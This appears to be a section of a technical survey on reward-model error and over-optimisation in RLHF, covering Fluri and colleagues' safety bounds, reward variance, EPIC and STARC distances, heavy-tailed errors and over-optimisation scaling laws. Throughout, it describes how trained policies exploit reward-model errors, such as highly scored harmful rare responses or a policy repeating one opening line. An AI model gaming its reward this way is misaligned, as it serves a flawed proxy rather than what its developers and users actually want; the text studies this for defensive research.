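Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) work out in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* when a low average error guarantees a good policy. They measure error as the average absolute difference between the fitted and target rewards, divided by the target's range. Regret is the target reward that a policy gives up, scaled from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call a data source safe for an error limit ε and a regret limit L if every reward function with an error of at most ε, when perfectly optimised, leads to a policy with regret below L.

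Their positive result is that any source that gives every response some probability is safe if ε is small enough. For single responses to one prompt, a sufficient condition is

ε < (probability of the rarest response) × L / √2,

and the researchers show that their general bound is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million and L is 0.1, the error must be below 0.00000007. No developer could verify this with a held-out set.

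For a fixed ε, many data sources are unsafe. A source is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and uses only responses whose total probability in the data is below ε. If we change the target reward by raising the scores of just those responses to the top of the range, the average error stays below ε, but the bad policy becomes optimal. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a harmful answer in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model could score this style highly with almost no effect on its average error, because the style is rare. If at least 1/ε bad policies exist and no two of them share a response, no data source is safe. With ε = 1%, a hundred distinct styles of harmful answer would be enough, because any dataset must give at least one of them a share of 1% or less.

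A KL penalty makes rare responses harder to reach but does not remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this result for RLHF with Bradley–Terry choices and comparisons drawn from the starting policy, provided that every prompt has a bad response that the starting policy produces rarely enough.

Suppose the starting policy gives a bad response one time in a million. The target reward for that response is 5 lower than for every other response, but the fitted reward is 1.4 higher and has no other error. With τ = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the bad response's relative probability by e^14, or about 1.2 million, and so produces it 55% of the time. The response appears in only about two comparisons per million, so the error adds 0.000003 to the average log loss.

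With the penalty, the trained policy has less regret than the starting policy if the data cover everything, the error is small enough, and the starting policy is not already optimal for the penalised target. For the case without a penalty, Fluri and colleagues give a set of linear inequalities that a source satisfies exactly when it is safe. But writing down the inequalities requires the target reward, so they are useful only for analysis and toy problems.

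These worst-case results cover every reward function with a low error, however unlikely training is to find it, and the researchers leave open how many real failures the results explain. Limited capacity may make such failures less likely, because a model that scores responses through shared features often cannot raise the scores of one rare style without also raising those of common responses, which would show up in the loss. But this depends on the features, and limited capacity also keeps the average error from reaching zero.

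### Why a more accurate reward can teach more slowly

A reward that ranks every response correctly can still be a poor training signal. Razin and colleagues study reward variance, the variance of the scores across a policy's own responses to a prompt. If the likely responses all have nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero and the policy barely changes.

The time policy gradient takes to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this lower limit by 10. For policies with a separate parameter for each response, training on a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow, while training on an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate reward scores one good response far above everything else and misranks the rest.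 Variance also depends on the policy, so a reward that works well for one starting policy can fail for another.

Their main experiment used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the target. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the starting policy's responses and responses from the public UltraFeedback dataset. They also compressed the target's scores to get a reward that ranks responses exactly as the target does but has little variance, and they put all the rewards on a common scale.

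| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed target | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Target | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained a policy of 2.8 billion parameters on each reward. Training on the compressed target raised the target reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the fitted rewards raised the target reward more than training on the target did. After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in target reward was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback responses.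 An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The negative correlations are little cause for concern, since they come from a handful of rewards, including one built to be accurate but slow to optimize. High variance also helps by making training faster. With longer training, the target reward levelled off sooner under the fitted rewards and sometimes fell. In a test of public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the target reward did not rise as much. For best-of-n sampling, which uses only the ranking, a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal.

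A developer can measure reward variance by scoring several responses per prompt from the starting policy, after putting the candidate rewards on a common scale. Low variance predicts slow training, but high variance is useful only if the reward also ranks responses well. Accuracy is still worth measuring, although *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between it and policy performance, and reward models of similar accuracy produced different policies.

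Raychev and colleagues found a similar mismatch with generative judges. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the reference model more often on a fixed test set, but judges that answered immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge also trained worse policies as its test accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.3%. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself was the cause.

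### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If the developer has a trusted but expensive reward to compare with, a direct distance avoids the cost of training a policy. Ordinary squared distance is unsuitable, because doubling every score changes it without changing any ranking. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC, which ignores scale and other changes that cannot affect the optimal policy. For single responses, this means subtracting each prompt's average reward and then computing

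distance = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards over a chosen set of responses. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. In the three-response example, the least-squares fit is 0.695 from the target and the log-loss fit is 0.719, so both are nearly unrelated to it. Their distance from each other is 1.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from optimising the wrong reward is at most the EPIC distance multiplied by K and a constant. K is an upper limit on how many times more often any outcome occurs under an optimal policy than in the chosen set. If the set is sampled from the starting policy, and the optimal policy always gives a response that the starting policy gave one time in a million, K is a million and the bound is too loose to be useful.

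Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that EPIC's bound compares regret with the size of the reward instead of the range that policies can achieve. Their own family of distances, STARC, also accounts for how actions lead to new situations, and it includes the distance that Skalse and Abate used. A STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret relative to the achievable range, so a small distance is necessary as well as sufficient for low regret. Any other distance that gives both bounds can differ from STARC only by bounded factors.

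On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, and the comparable STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856. Estimates are less reliable in large environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.9 instead of zero, though the method still put the rewards in the expected order. Skalse and Abate note that on a version of the distance that runs from 0 to 1, almost all pairs of rewards have a distance close to 0.5, so 0.4 is a poor result.

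For single responses, most of the difference between EPIC and STARC disappears, and neither avoids the problem of rare responses. Suppose there are a million possible responses, half good and half bad. Raising the reward of one bad response just above that of the good ones makes it the optimal choice, but changes the EPIC distance by only 0.001. The STARC guarantee still holds, but its constant grows with the number of responses.

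Developers rarely have the target reward, so the most practical use of these distances is to compare fitted rewards with one another, such as the original fit and its reweighted versions. Gleave and colleagues also suggest clustering rewards from different methods or datasets, arguing that a larger cluster is more likely to be right. This assumes that the methods make different mistakes, which is doubtful if they all learn from the same raters.

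### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

The size of a fitted reward's errors matters as well as their frequency. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the fitted reward as true utility plus an error and consider how likely the starting policy is to produce very large errors. The error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

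If the fitted reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve any average reward with almost no KL divergence. The policy copies the starting policy nearly all the time and occasionally gives a response with an enormous score. To raise the average by at least 10, it can give responses with scores above x with probability 10/x. The cost depends on how rare such responses were:

| Score threshold x | KL divergence if the tail is 1/x² | KL divergence if the tail is e^(−x) |
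|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the required KL divergence approaches zero as the scores get more extreme. It stays near 10 with the light tail, so in that case a limit on KL divergence also limits the reward. If the heavy tail comes from the errors and true utility is light-tailed, the policy gains reward with almost no gain in utility. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility is unbounded, the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty.

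Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the reward distributions mostly had light tails. Scores for 16,000 responses from a chatbot looked roughly normal. For random tokens, it was unclear whether the larger model's scores had a light tail. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would incur a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

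This is reassuring for those two models, but light tails alone do not make a KL penalty sufficient. The guarantee also requires errors to be independent of utility, which the researchers think is false in practice. For instance, a reward model that gives longer responses higher scores makes errors that depend on response quality, because better answers tend to be longer. Bounding the scores rules out heavy tails but does not prevent the one-in-a-million failure, where the bad response needed a lead of only 1.4. The heavy-tail results show only that harmful low-KL policies exist, and training may not find them.

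### Over-optimisation in practice

The classic measurements of how far a policy can optimise a reward come from Gao and colleagues. Their target was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they used in place of human raters, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers make the target model larger to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a finite network to capture. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the fitted reward kept rising as optimisation continued, while the target reward rose and then fell.

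Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The target reward followed

- gain = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- gain = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, they chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, while β fell as the reward model grew. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a modest fall in β can move it a long way. With α = 1, for illustration, reducing β from 1/2 to 1/3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 55.

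Reward models with the same validation loss also tended to withstand optimisation about equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data, though the researchers call this evidence weak. Their labels had no noise, so the lowest achievable loss was zero and all of the validation loss was excess loss. In this setting, then, excess loss was informative about later over-optimisation. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the target reward at a given KL divergence, but the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

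Later work found similar curves in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to win rates for DPO and related methods, with half the error of a quadratic fit. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites the same paper for the finding that a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter model.

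The amount of comparison data also limits how far optimisation can usefully go. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that the gain in target reward is at most

s √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where s is the standard deviation of the target reward, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof assumes that rewards are independent and normally distributed, so comparisons reveal nothing about responses outside the data. If p = 1 and the data are the limiting factor, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the bound by only 37%. The permitted KL divergence should therefore grow no faster than the logarithm of the dataset.

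The experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters support slow growth in the best achievable gain more clearly than they support the exact formula. For the smallest model without label noise, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in this gain, but ln M explained 99.0%. New comparisons can extend the useful range, though *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining brings diminishing gains.

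Raychev and colleagues (October 2026) tested larger, generative judges. They rated policies by Elo, a score computed from wins and losses, and a 32-billion-parameter model decided each comparison. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1488, 1549 and 1719 when trained with judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters that answered immediately. With judges that reasoned first, it peaked slightly higher under the 8-billion-parameter judge (1507) than under the 14-billion-parameter one (1451). Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, 130 points on average compared with 60 for the others.

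Policy size mattered more than Gao and colleagues had found. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Gao and colleagues located the peak by KL divergence rather than by training step, and a larger policy may move further with each step.

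The reference model is a weak point in all these experiments because a policy can exploit its errors too. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the best policies from the two kinds of judge, the immediate-answer policies won only 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to confirm their advantage. One highly rated policy began 94% of its stories with the same line.
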